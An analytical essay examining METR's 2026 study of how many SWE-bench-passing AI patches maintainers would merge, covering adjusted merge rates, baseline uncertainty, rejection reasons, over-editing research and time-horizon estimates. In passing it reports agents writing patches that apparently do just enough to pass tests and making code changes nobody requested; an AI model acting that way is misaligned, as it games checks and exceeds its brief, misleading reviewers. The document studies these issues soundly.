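The golden patches are finished versions. OpenAI notes in an analysis of coding benchmarks that open-source pull requests often result from long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. The maintainers in METR's study were therefore comparing an agent's first draft with code that a human contributor may have revised several times at a maintainer's request. A fairer test of AI against humans would use the contributors' first drafts or let the agents revise. METR says explicitly that it is not comparing agents and humans under equal conditions.

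A second chance might have helped the agents, since there is good evidence that revising patches helps when tests are the judge. In *SWE-Review*, Wang, Chen and colleagues had one AI agent review another's patch for a SWE-bench Verified issue, then had the patch revised based on the review. Repeating this raised the share of issues resolved by up to 29.4 percentage points. The benefit depended heavily on how good the first patches were. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the reviewer, the share resolved rose from 27.5% to 52.6% for the weakest of three models, but only from 72.2% to 75.2% for the strongest.

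That experiment measured whether patches passed the tests, whereas METR studied patches that had already passed. Fixing a verbose function or a violation of the project's style after a maintainer has pointed it out may be easier than finding a bug, but these results can't show that. The reviewer, Claude Opus 4.6, may also have supplied much of the skill, since it was probably better at programming than the weakest model it was helping.

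METR thinks that better instructions and more effort to get good work out of the agents could probably solve many of the remaining problems. It proposes a future study comparing how long AI agents and humans take to reach a finished patch, including every round of review. The study would also measure how much of a maintainer's time the feedback takes, since even if an agent can fix everything it is told to fix, someone still has to read the first draft and identify the problems.

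### Decisions with no consequences

None of the code the maintainers accepted went into a real project. This could have made them more lenient, since they wouldn't have to maintain the code, or stricter, since no users were waiting for a fix. METR doesn't estimate either effect.

One advantage of the artificial setting is that METR's maintainers had to read each patch and give a reason for rejecting it. Real projects reject pull requests for many reasons unrelated to the code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests by AI agents in popular GitHub projects. Only 35.7% had clearly failed because of the agent's work. Another 31.2% were closed for reasons such as inactivity or because another pull request already did the same job, and the researchers could find no reason for the remaining 33.1%. The METR maintainers'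 decisions are therefore better evidence about the code than a real project's merge records, but a poor forecast of how many AI pull requests a real project would merge.

Real maintainers can also fix a small problem themselves, an option that METR's study did not count. Peralta and colleagues found that reviewers had added their own changes to 28 of 364 merged agent pull requests, or 7.7%. Reviewers who edited the code or asked for revisions commonly did so over missing tests, the setup of automatic checks or the project's conventions, and less often over whether the code worked. A maintainer in METR's study who would have corrected a variable name and merged the patch still had to either accept it as it stood or request changes. The progress score partly makes up for this, since the maintainer could request changes and still rate the patch as 95% of the way there.

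## How many passing patches the maintainers would have merged

The maintainers accepted far fewer patches than the automated grader passed. Averaged over the five models, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the grader's pass rate (standard error 2.7, 95% confidence interval about 19 to 29). To get the adjusted merge rate, METR takes the share of all attempted issues for which maintainers accepted the model's patch and divides it by 0.68, the share of golden patches they accepted. If they accepted a model's patches on 34% of issues, its adjusted merge rate would be 50%. The grader's scores need no correction because every golden patch passes the tests.

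Without the correction, the gap is 34.9 points, with a standard error of 2.2. This raw gap reflects how four maintainers judged these patches. The adjusted gap also accounts for the same maintainers rejecting 15 of the 47 golden patches.

### What "roughly half" means

Both gaps are calculated over every issue a model attempted, including those where its patch failed the tests, but the claim that maintainers would reject roughly half covers only passing patches. Calculating that rejection rate from the gaps requires the average pass rate and merge rate, which METR plots for each model but does not state in its text. The table shows both rates, reconstructed from the 265 passing patches, the 475 attempts (five models with 95 issues each) and the raw gap.

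| Measure | Calculation | Reconstructed average |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's pass rate | 265 ÷ 475 | 56% |
| Raw merge rate | 56% minus the raw gap of 34.9 points | 21% |
| Adjusted merge rate | 21% ÷ 0.68 | 31% |
| Conditional merge rate (accepted share of passing patches) | 21% ÷ 56% | 37% |
| Conditional merge rate relative to golden patches | 37% ÷ 68% | 55% |

The maintainers accepted around 100 of the 265 passing patches and asked for changes to the rest. If they had accepted AI patches as often as golden ones, they would have accepted about 180. They accepted 55% of that number, and the 45% shortfall is the "roughly half" in the headline.

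The reconstruction gives an adjusted gap of 25 points, slightly above the published 24.2. Rounding and the 2% of patches that METR excluded as corrupted may each explain part of the difference. Working backwards from the two published gaps gives a pass rate of 58%, a raw merge rate of 23%, and a final ratio of 58%. The shortfall is therefore between 42% and 45%, which METR rounds up to half.

The shortfall also differs between models. METR reports that raw merge rates were roughly a third to a half of the grader's pass rates. Dividing by 0.68 raises that range to between about half and almost three quarters, so the shortfall was about a quarter for the model with the best ratio and about half for the model with the worst.

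METR originally asked about a model that scores 60% on SWE-bench Verified. At the average ratio, maintainers like these would accept its first attempt on roughly 22% of issues, or about 33% after the correction for their strictness with human code.

### Patches that were nearly good enough

METR repeated the analysis with a lower bar. It counted a patch as a success if it passed the grader and the maintainer's progress score put it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

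The raw gap shrank from 34.9 to 23.8 points. If every patch the maintainers accepted also met the 80% threshold, which seems safe to assume, then about a third of the passing AI patches they rejected were close to acceptable, and the other two thirds needed more than minor fixes.

Golden patches did better on this measure. About 85% of them, or 40 of the 47, reached the bar, and their average rating was about 90%. About eight of the 15 rejected golden patches were therefore near misses. METR concludes that the maintainers' subjective judgment plays some part in whether a nearly ready patch is merged. The same is presumably true of AI patches, but a smaller share of their rejections were near misses, so personal taste probably explains less of their result.

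METR says the scores under the lower bar are again roughly half of the grader's. That fits the uncorrected figures, in which about 57% of passing AI patches met the bar. But 85% of golden patches met it, and correcting for this raises the AI figure to about two thirds. About a third of passing AI patches therefore fell short even of a standard that METR calls fairly low.

### Differences between the three projects

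The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest, with standard errors between 4 and 5 points. The difference between scikit-learn and Sphinx could easily be chance. Pytest's gap is about 20 points larger than Sphinx's and 25 points larger than scikit-learn's. Both differences are roughly three standard errors or more, so sampling chance is unlikely to explain them.

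Pytest had only one reviewer, so the cause may be that reviewer or the project itself. Pytest also supplied the fewest issues. Brand and Denain list Sphinx and scikit-learn among the five largest projects in SWE-bench Verified, but not pytest.

METR doesn't say whether it divided each project's merge rate by that project's own golden-patch baseline or by the overall 68%. If it used the overall figure, nothing corrects for a reviewer who is equally hard on everyone's code, and the pytest gap partly reflects that reviewer's strictness. Separate baselines would correct for this, but the pytest correction would then depend on a small number of human patches.

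The main finding holds without pytest. The average gap would then be between 18 and 23 points, and maintainers would still have rejected many more patches than expected from how often they rejected the golden patches.

### What the correction assumes

Dividing by 0.68 corrects for maintainers who reject good patches, but not for maintainers who accept bad ones. A little algebra shows how much this could matter.

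Suppose every passing patch either deserves a merge or doesn't, and let *q* be the share that does. Maintainers accept deserving patches at a rate *a* and undeserving ones at a rate *b*. The share of passing patches they accept, *m*, is then:

*m* = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*

Here *qa* represents the good patches they accept and (1 − *q*)*b* the bad ones they let through. Solving for *q* gives:

*q* = (*m* − *b*) ÷ (*a* − *b*)

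In the reconstruction above, *m* is 0.374. If all golden patches deserve to be merged, and maintainers accept good AI patches at the same rate, *a* is 0.68. METR's division is the case where *b* is zero, meaning maintainers never accept a bad patch. Then *q* is 0.374 ÷ 0.68, or 55%.

Now suppose the maintainers accept one bad patch in ten (*b* = 0.1). Then *q*, the share of patches that deserve a merge, falls to 0.274 ÷ 0.58, or 47%, because some of the accepted patches were bad. In this respect, the correction overstates how well the AI models did.

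Nobody measured *b*, but it was probably above zero, since the maintainers had no automatic checks to warn them of broken code. The study's one hint about its size comes from 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the grader. METR had maintainers review them, and they accepted a patch on only one issue. METR treats that case as the grader's mistake, but it could equally be the maintainer's. If *b* were one in 27, *q* would be 52%. But a bad patch that passes the tests is probably harder to spot than one that fails them, so the true rate for passing patches may be higher.

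The value of *a* is also uncertain. If maintainers recognised AI code and held it to a higher standard, they might have accepted only 60% of the good AI patches. With *b* at zero, that would raise *q* to 62%. If they also accepted a tenth of the bad patches, the two errors would almost cancel, and *q* would fall to 55%.

Some golden patches may not have deserved a merge either, at least by the standards of 2026. Even so, the 55% means that maintainers accepted passing AI patches a little over half as often as human patches that their projects had merged. The assumption about *b* matters only if you want to conclude that about half of the passing patches were not good enough.

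### Good patches that the grader failed

METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected all 31 patches that failed the tests. If maintainers would have accepted some of them, the merge rate should be higher and the gap smaller.

About 210 of the 475 attempts failed. If maintainers would have accepted 3.7% of them, the same proportion as the one issue in 27, the raw merge rate would rise by 1.6 percentage points and the adjusted rate by 2.4. METR ran a correction of this kind and got results similar to those of its main analysis.

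But one case in 27 is weak evidence. It is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, which would reduce the adjusted gap to about 13 points. METR also did not choose the 31 patches at random.

A separate estimate suggests that the real figure is much closer to METR's. Brand and Denain read 40 of the 85 issues that none of the top five leaderboard entries had solved, and judged 14 to have unfair tests or unclear descriptions. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are flawed. If the models failed every flawed problem, those problems would account for between a tenth and a quarter of the failures in METR's sample. If maintainers had accepted the patches for those problems as often as they accepted passing ones, they would have approved about 4% to 8% of all failing patches.

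The uncertainty about what maintainers would have done with non-passing patches affects only the gaps, not the finding that they would reject roughly half of passing patches.

### How much depends on 47 human patches

METR says it treats the golden baseline of 68% as exact when it calculates its confidence intervals. But the baseline comes from 32 acceptances out of 47, and a different random half of the golden patches could easily have given another figure. A standard 95% interval for 32 out of 47 runs from about 54% to 80%.

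The result depends heavily on where the baseline falls within that range. At a baseline of 54%, maintainers accepted passing AI patches 69% as often as golden ones, and the adjusted gap is about 17 points. At 80%, the ratio falls to 47% and the gap grows to about 30 points. So even if every other number in the study is exactly right, the "roughly half" of passing patches that would be rejected could be anywhere from a little under a third to slightly more than half.

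Including this uncertainty would raise the standard error of the adjusted gap from 2.7 to about 4.1 points and widen the 95% interval to run from 16 to 32 points, still far from zero. For the gap to disappear, the baseline would have to be about 37%, with the maintainers accepting only 18 of the 47 golden patches instead of 32. The baseline is therefore good enough to establish that there is a gap, but the size of the gap remains rather uncertain.

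### What resampling single patches leaves out

METR used bootstrapping, which redraws single patches at random. This treats each patch as separate evidence, although five models attempted the same issues. If an issue has an obvious quick fix that the maintainer dislikes, several models may submit it, and the maintainer may reject each patch for the same reason. Five such rejections are weaker evidence about AI patches in general than five rejections on different issues.

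METR's standard error of 2.2 points for the raw gap matches what the standard formula gives for 475 fully independent attempts. The true standard error is larger, by an amount that depends on how similar the outcomes were within each issue, which METR doesn't report. With a moderate correlation of 0.3, it would be about 3.2 points, which alone would not threaten the main finding.

The small number of projects is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to apply the result elsewhere. If the three projects were a random sample of all the open-source projects of interest, the average gap, counting each project equally, would be 28 points, with a 95% interval from about −4 to 61. The interval is wide because there are only three values and they differ so much. This is a harsh test, and each of the three projects shows a clear gap by itself, so the interval doesn't suggest that the gap might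 be zero in the projects METR studied. But the study provides little information about how large the gap would be in a fourth project with a different maintainer.

### What METR claimed and what the press reported

METR published the study on March 10, 2026 in *Notes*, a section of its website for "rough/unpolished research updates and speculation". METR cautions that the agents had only a single attempt and that the comparison with humans was unequal. It also does not claim that benchmarks carry no information, or that people should stop using them to compare models.

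METR claims that it is hard to translate a benchmark score into real-world usefulness, and that forecasters should treat such scores as one piece of evidence among several. It suspects that similar problems affect other benchmarks that people interpret in terms of human work, such as GDPval-AA and UpBench, though it tested neither.

The Decoder reported most of these caveats, including the single attempt and the missing automatic checks. But it also wrote that about half of the passing solutions "would never get merged into the actual codebase", which overstates the maintainers' judgment. They had only requested changes, and nobody asked them whether they would accept a revised version. They also requested changes to about a third of the golden patches, all of which had been merged. METR's title, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, invites this misunderstanding because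 it omits that the maintainers were judging first submissions.

The Decoder also argued that the result undermines comparisons between individual models, although METR had specifically said that it was not advising against them. The argument has some merit in the case of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. They passed the tests on 61 and 60 issues respectively, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. Small differences in score can therefore hide differences that a maintainer would care about. A large difference, such as the one between 30 passing patches for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, is much less likely to mislead.

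LeadDev wrote that maintainers would reject between half and two thirds of the passing patches, depending on the model. This is correct for the raw rates, before adjusting for how often the same maintainers rejected human code. But the article also says that the average merge rate was 24.2 points below the benchmark scores, which is the adjusted gap. The raw gap is 34.9 points. A reader who combined the article's two figures would either underestimate the raw number of rejections or overestimate the adjusted number.

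METR's summary in the index of its notes is also less precise than the study. It attributes the patches to "recent AI agents", although the oldest of the five models was 21 months old when the study appeared.

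## Why maintainers turned down patches that passed

The maintainers gave one main reason for each patch they rejected. METR ranks these reasons, from least to most serious, as poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure of core functionality. Its results chart also has an "other" group for rejections with no documented reason.

The chart counts each rejection under only one reason, so it probably understates how common badly written code was. A patch that was both buggy and badly written would presumably appear under core functionality.

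### How a patch can pass and still be rejected

A made-up bug from Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, is a useful illustration. A function called `parse_date` turns text into a date. An issue reports that it raises an error when the text is empty, when it should return nothing. The test checks only that case, and the human fix is two lines long. The following patches, also invented, would all pass the test, and each would belong in a different one of METR's categories:

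- Core functionality: the issue also complained about text made up only of spaces, but the patch handles only text that is completely empty.
- Breaks other code: the patch changes a shared text-cleaning function so that it returns nothing for empty text. `parse_date` now works, but the code that prints addresses uses the same function and crashes on a blank line. The tests for addresses are in a file that the automated grader doesn't run.
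- Code quality: the patch works in every case, but it adds 40 lines of checks that another function in the project already performs.

Real patches fail in similar ways. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Django issue about duplicate results from a database. Django's developers quickly accepted a fix that called `distinct()`, which removes duplicates, because it passed the tests. They reverted it after finding that it didn't work properly with PostgreSQL, a popular database. The issue stayed open for nearly ten years, until developers compared three solutions in a new pull request and chose a different fix from the original. When Yu, Wang and colleagues gave the issue to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, it also used `distinct()`, and its patch passed all of SWE-bench's tests.

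METR published four of its maintainers' reviews as examples. Two rejected a patch for code quality, one for core functionality and one for breaking other code. METR gives the share of rejections for each reason only in its chart. The Decoder reported that "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections were for basic functional errors. Simon Ritter of Azul told LeadDev that maintainers rarely rejected patches for breaking other code, which he took as a sign that passing patches work for the project.

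Ritter's interpretation may be too generous. Damage to other code is the hardest fault to see by reading a patch, so without automatic checks METR's maintainers may have missed some patches that had it, or noticed only their style.

### Wrong patches and unwanted patches

Maintainers may reject a patch because it is wrong in a way the tests missed, or because it works but they don't want it in that form. Better tests would catch many of the wrong patches. But a working patch that duplicates an existing function will pass any test of what the program does, so catching the duplication requires reading the code or scoring it against a rubric, as some later benchmarks do.

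METR's maintainers rejected about 165 of 265 passing patches, and probably at least half of those rejected patches worked. Wang, Pradel and Liu estimated in 2025 that 11% of passing patches were definitely wrong and 29.6% behaved differently from the golden patch, the fix the project had originally merged. If METR's patches were similar and the maintainers caught every wrong one, wrong patches would explain roughly 30 of the rejections. Even if every difference in behaviour were an error, they would explain only about 80. The maintainers also rejected some golden patches, which suggests that they turned down working code.

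It isn't always clear whether a patch is wrong or just unwanted. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Pydantic, a Python library that checks and converts data. A contributor wanted to let users leave out certain extra fields when they save data. The first version worked, but a reviewer objected that it would break other people's programs by changing a public format they relied on, and suggested adding an optional setting instead.

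Yu, Wang and colleagues give another example from Django's function for locking a file so that two programs don't change it at once. The project wants the function to catch only the error that means the file is already in use. An agent's patch caught every operating-system error, so a different fault could look like a locked file. A maintainer could reasonably put this under any of METR's three reasons.

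Yu, Wang and colleagues also tested whether patches that pass the tests are more likely to respect a project's design. They used language models to extract design rules from past code reviews, had people check which rules applied to which issues, and had three models vote on whether each patch followed them. On SWE-bench Verified issues from Django and SymPy, three agents passed the tests 70% to 77% of the time, but 36% to 43% of their patches broke at least one rule. Passing the tests was almost unrelated to following the rules, as METR's 2025 pilot had suggested.

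Human experts agreed with the models' votes only 80.8% of the time, so the individual verdicts are noisy. Random errors would make any real link between good design and passing tests look weaker, so the true link may be somewhat stronger than the measured one.

### Differences between the five models

METR describes how the reasons for failure changed from one model to the next. In this chart, a patch counts as a pass only if the maintainers also accepted it.

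Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 51 patches that passed the tests, up from 30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and METR reports a large increase in accepted patches. But the maintainers also found more failures of core functionality among the passing patches. The newer model passed on many more issues, some of them presumably harder, and a few of those patches may have done just enough to satisfy the tests, so the increase in failures doesn't necessarily mean that its patches were more careless overall.

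Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on nine more issues than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches. METR found that the change was mainly from patches that failed the tests to patches whose only problem was code quality. This is still progress, because tidying a working patch is usually easier than repairing a broken one.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. It passed on only three more issues, so the benchmark didn't measure most of the improvement. LeadDev wrote that newer models like Sonnet 4.5 had largely overcome core failures but still struggled to meet human quality standards.

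Yu, Wang and colleagues found some support for METR's finding that GPT-5 wrote weaker code than the Anthropic models. They tested models on larger issues from other projects, using the same harness for each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed all the applicable design rules in 50.2% of its patches and GPT-5 in 39.1%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 did so in about 41%, so the gap may be due to Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing unusually well rather than GPT-5 doing unusually badly.

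All these comparisons are uncertain. With about 60 passing patches per model, two equally good models could easily differ by up to 17 percentage points in the share of patches maintainers accept. METR doesn't report whether the differences for each rejection reason are statistically significant.

### What a linter, a style guide or a round of comments would fix

METR didn't test its view that better instructions would solve many of the quality problems. Other researchers have tested parts of the idea, though not on METR's patches.

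The easiest remedy is a linter, a tool that checks code for flaws such as unused variables and code that catches an error and ignores it. *LLMLOOP* (2026) describes a system that runs a linter once the code passes its tests, sends the warnings back to the model, and repeats the process until none remain or it reaches a limit. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) likewise reports that external feedback lets cheaper coding agents repair rule violations.

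This would address only some of the complaints about quality. *Checkstyle+* (2025) cites a comparison in which linters were best at formatting and fixed rules, while language models had an advantage where a rule depended on context. A typical linter wouldn't detect that 40 new lines duplicate what an existing function does under another name.

A project can also put its style guide in the agent's instructions, and many now keep a file for this, often called AGENTS.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) tested such files with four agents. The agents generally followed the instructions, but the files raised costs and did not significantly change how many tasks the agents completed. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no measurable gain in correctness in three Python projects.

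These results don't show whether a style guide would satisfy maintainers, because a style guide is mainly meant to improve things other than correctness. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) similarly points out that research on agents that restructure code has measured generic quality but not whether the code follows the developers' own guidance.

He and colleagues came closer to answering the question. They built 303 repair tasks in 75 Python projects around requirements from real code reviews. One set of tests checked whether the patch fixed the bug, and another checked whether it met the reviewer's requirement. Each model attempted every task once with the requirement in its instructions and once without.

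| Model | Patches that fixed the bug, without → with the requirement stated | Share of those that met the requirement, without → with it stated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% → 74.9% | 54.6% → 70.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.6% → 61.7% | 50.7% → 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.0% → 66.7% | 54.2% → 64.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% → 9.2% | 20.8% → 46.4% |

Stating the requirement eliminated about a third of GPT-5.5's violations, but 30% of its working patches still broke the stated rule. This test is easier than following a real style guide, because the agent was given the relevant rule and didn't have to find it among dozens. On the other hand, He and colleagues left out requests about formatting, naming and documentation, which may be easier to follow. The models also fixed fewer bugs when given the extra requirement, although with one attempt per task, some of that drop could be chance.

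The third remedy is to let the agent revise its patch. Yu, Wang and colleagues gave agents the relevant design rules after their first attempt and asked them to improve the patch. The share of patches that violated a rule fell from 37.2% to 30.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 39.9% to 35.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 passed slightly more tests after revising, but the other models passed fewer.

In one revised patch, the agent only partly followed the project's rule that contributors should use its existing functions for finding a minimum or maximum. The agent recognised that it should reuse them but didn't make them the first choice, so in some cases the patch still used the agent's own version.

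A maintainer's comments might work better than a general rule, because a comment like "Use the function on line 80" is easier to act on. Some of the remaining violations may also be mistakes by the models that judged the patches. In METR's study, maintainers rated about a third of the passing patches they rejected as at least 80% finished, and one round of comments would probably help those patches most.

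### Unneeded edits in newer agents' patches

Verbose code is one of METR's examples of poor quality, and developers often complain that agents change more than they need to. In November 2026, Goel and colleagues at Microsoft published a study of how much of an agent's patch is necessary. They examined 7,660 patches that had passed their tests, written by 18 models. Of these patches, 6,728 were for SWE-bench Verified and 932 were for DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks in five programming languages. All the main results use one harness, GitHub's Copilot CLI. The 18 models include none of the five that METR tested, and most are much newer than those five.

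The researchers split each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines. They removed one block at a time, reran the benchmark's tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. In their `parse_date` example, an agent adds the fix, an input type check, and a debug logging line, and renames a variable. Only the fix is needed, so the patch scores one out of four.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer, but 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation, which a maintainer may well want. Outside test files, the agents changed only 1.09 times as many lines. On DeepSWE, where the tasks mostly involve building new features, 58% of the extra edits were code.

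The table shows the average share of code blocks that were needed, for a selection of the models.

| Author of the patches | Issues resolved, SWE-bench Verified | Code needed, SWE-bench Verified | Code needed, DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human developers | – | 86.4% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.0% | 94.6% | 79.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.6% | 92.2% | 81.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 90.0% | 79.0% |
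| GPT-6 Astra | 84.4% | 88.9% | 74.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.4% | 78.9% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% | 76.5% | 74.8% |
| Average of all models | – | 88.7% | 79.7% |

On SWE-bench Verified, 11 of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than the developers, and only three Gemini Flash models left significantly more. The number of issues a model resolved was unrelated to how much unneeded code it left. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored almost the same, but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded blocks per issue while Gemini left 1.23. On DeepSWE, however, models that completed more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code.

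The comparison with human developers depends on how you define "needed", because tests miss some useful code. Goel and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol write small scripts to see what changed when they removed a block the tests could pass without. They counted an agent's block as needed if it made the program behave more like the developer's version. Under this stricter check, the developers' average rose to 97.0% and the agents' to 92.5%, which reversed the result.

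But the stricter check favours the developers. It compares their code with their own patch, so any block they wrote that affects the program's behaviour automatically counts as needed. When the researchers counted every block that affected behaviour as needed, whoever wrote it, the agents were slightly ahead again, at 97.8%. So the study doesn't show whether agents or people write more unneeded code.

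A maintainer can't safely ignore the extra code. About 89% of the agents' blocks that weren't needed to pass the tests still changed what the program did. In 45% of cases, the developer's version behaved like the agent's code without the block, so the agent had probably made a change nobody asked for. In another 35%, the block matched the developer's version, but the tests didn't cover it.

The measure also misses much of the code a maintainer would call verbose. If an agent writes a 40-line block where two lines would do, the whole block counts as needed. Goel and colleagues haven't yet asked human reviewers which blocks they would remove.

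Of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks on SWE-bench Verified, only 154 came from steps where the agent was exploring or debugging, while 83% came from writing the fix itself. So for agents like these, deleting debugging files, as METR did for its patches, would remove very little of the unneeded code. Missing tests may also be less of a problem than in METR's 2025 pilot, since 81.5% of the patches added or changed tests. In a sample of issues, the agents' tests caught 68% of the bugs the researchers planted, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files.

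Goel and colleagues tried two main ways to remove the unneeded code automatically, and judged both by the stricter check. One was to delete each block in turn and keep the deletion if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed. This removed 67% of the unneeded code, but more than half of the deleted blocks were needed, and 11% of the patches no longer resolved the issue. It also worked only for the 2,495 patches with suitable tests. The other was to ask a model to justify every part of the patch, and drop anything the model couldn't justify. This broke fewer than 2% of patches, but left almost two thirds of the unneeded code in place.

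## Whether mergeable code was improving as fast as test scores

METR fitted a straight line to the five models' automated-grader pass rates by release date, and another to their adjusted merge rates. The pass-rate line rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster, which METR treats as weak evidence that mergeable code was improving more slowly than test scores. Within about a week, a blogger had reanalysed the merge rates and concluded that they weren't improving at all.

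### The difference in yearly gains

The table shows how much the estimate depends on the method. A positive number means the grader's pass rate rose faster than the maintainers' merge rate.

| Version of the comparison | Difference (points per year) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted for the golden baseline | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| All five models, unadjusted | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Counting patches rated at least 80% finished, unadjusted | 12.3 | 4.0 |
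| Leading models only, adjusted | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn only, adjusted | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx only, adjusted | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest only, adjusted | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The main estimate has a 95% interval from about −1 to 20 points a year, so it falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. That interval is too narrow, because METR calculated it for these five models only, without accounting for how a different selection might change the result, and treated the golden baseline of 68% as exact. Moving the baseline across its plausible range, from 54% to 80%, changes the estimate from about 5 points a year to about 12.

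The "leading models" row leaves out GPT-5, which METR did not count as state of the art when it came out. Removing that model cuts the estimate by more than half, to 4.1. The standard error rises to 12.1, which is strangely large because dropping one model of five should raise it only to 6 or 7, and METR doesn't explain the jump. With either standard error, the estimate is indistinguishable from zero.

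The results also differ by project. On scikit-learn issues, the merge rate rose faster than the pass rate, although that could easily be chance. The difference between scikit-learn and Sphinx is less likely to be chance, at more than two and a half standard errors.

Combining the adjusted and unadjusted estimates shows how fast each rate rose. The grader's pass rate rose by about 28 percentage points a year, while the merge rate rose by about 12.5 points, or 18.5 after the correction. The dispute is about how fast the merge rate rose.

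The difference in percentage points is also a misleading way to compare the two trends. If maintainers had accepted the average share of passing patches, 37%, from every model, each extra 10 points on the tests would have added only 3.7 points to the merge rate. With the pass rate rising by 28 points a year, the unadjusted gap would have widened by about 17.5 points a year, but it actually widened by 15.5. So passing patches didn't become less mergeable, and may have become slightly more so. The gap grew because there were more passing patches and maintainers rejected a roughly steady proportion of them.

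The gap can't keep growing this way, because a pass rate can't exceed 100%. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, lists several 2026 models that resolve more than 90% of SWE-bench Verified. Once the pass rate has almost no room to rise, any improvement in the merge rate narrows the gap.

### Time horizons by tests and by maintainers

METR also expressed the results as time horizons. The calculation goes as follows:

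1. Give each issue a length, meaning the time a person would need to fix it. The developers who screened SWE-bench Verified had sorted the issues into bands, such as 15 minutes to an hour. METR used the geometric mean of each band's two ends, which for that band is 30 minutes.
2. Mark each of the model's attempts as a success or a failure.
3. Fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that describes how the chance of success falls as issues get longer.
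4. Read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the time horizon.

The curve has the formula

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

where *p* is the chance of success on an issue of length *t*. The fitting procedure chooses the two other numbers, *h* and *β*, that make the observed successes and failures most likely. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half, so *h* is the time horizon. The slope *β* describes how sharply success falls with length. If *β* is 1, a model with a horizon of 40 minutes succeeds on 80% of 10-minute issues and 20% of issues that take 160 minutes.

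METR did this once with the grader's verdicts and once with the maintainers'.

| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR calls this roughly a sevenfold overstatement by the tests. It considers the large difference in level its most robust finding about time horizons. (METR's chart gives the average difference as 27.5 hours, but the figures in the table show that it must mean minutes.)

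The exact numbers are much less certain, because SWE-bench Verified contains few long tasks. Vals AI counts only 45 of the 500 issues as taking a person more than an hour, and METR's sample had only 95 issues. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from the two bands below an hour, and the curve has to extend beyond them to reach 50%.

The maintainers' horizons are the most vulnerable to this problem, since all five fall within the shortest band, under 15 minutes. METR doesn't give the lower end of that band. A lower end of one minute would place all the band's issues at about 4 minutes, while five minutes would place them at about 9, so a horizon of 2 or 8 minutes depends heavily on that choice. METR also doesn't mention correcting these horizons for the maintainers' rejection of human patches. If it fitted the curve to the maintainers' raw decisions, part of the sevenfold difference comes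 from their general strictness.

METR declined to draw a conclusion about how fast the two time horizons were growing. Its best estimate was that the doubling time was 9.8 months shorter for the horizon based on tests than for the one based on maintainers' decisions. But the 95% interval ran from 158 months shorter to two months longer, which METR described as too wide to take seriously.

### Why the sevenfold figure doesn't transfer

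It may be a mistake to divide every figure by seven in METR's main time horizon series, which many people use to forecast AI progress. Doing so would reduce the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the top model in that series in March 2026, from about 12 hours to less than two.

The maintainer study doesn't justify applying its ratio to METR's main series. That series uses a different set of about 230 tasks, ranging in length from one second to more than 20 hours, and models usually attempt each one eight times. METR hasn't asked maintainers to review those solutions, so nobody knows how many of the successful ones a human reviewer would reject. The ratio also varies within the study: it is about two for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 20 for GPT-5.

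The slope, *β*, depends on the tasks and the model, so the same fall in success rates would produce a different ratio of time horizons with another set of tasks or another model. If switching from tests to maintainers cut a model's success on issues of a certain length from 66% to 30% without changing the slope, the time horizon would shrink by a factor of 6.6 with a *β* of 0.8, but only 2.7 with a *β* of 1.5.

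The main series is also sensitive to such choices, despite its wider range. Alexander Barry, in a March 2026 note for METR, tried several reasonable alternatives to the standard curve and found that they lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. In one test, he changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success. This made Claude Opus 4.6's record strictly better, but the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper.

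Barry also found that when METR estimates a task's length without timing anyone, about one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of four. All the task lengths in SWE-bench Verified are estimates of this kind.

### The claim that models had stopped improving

Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a blog post from March 2026, focused on the merge rates. Its author thought METR's rising line described them poorly, because the chart seemed to show one step up in late 2024 and no further rise.

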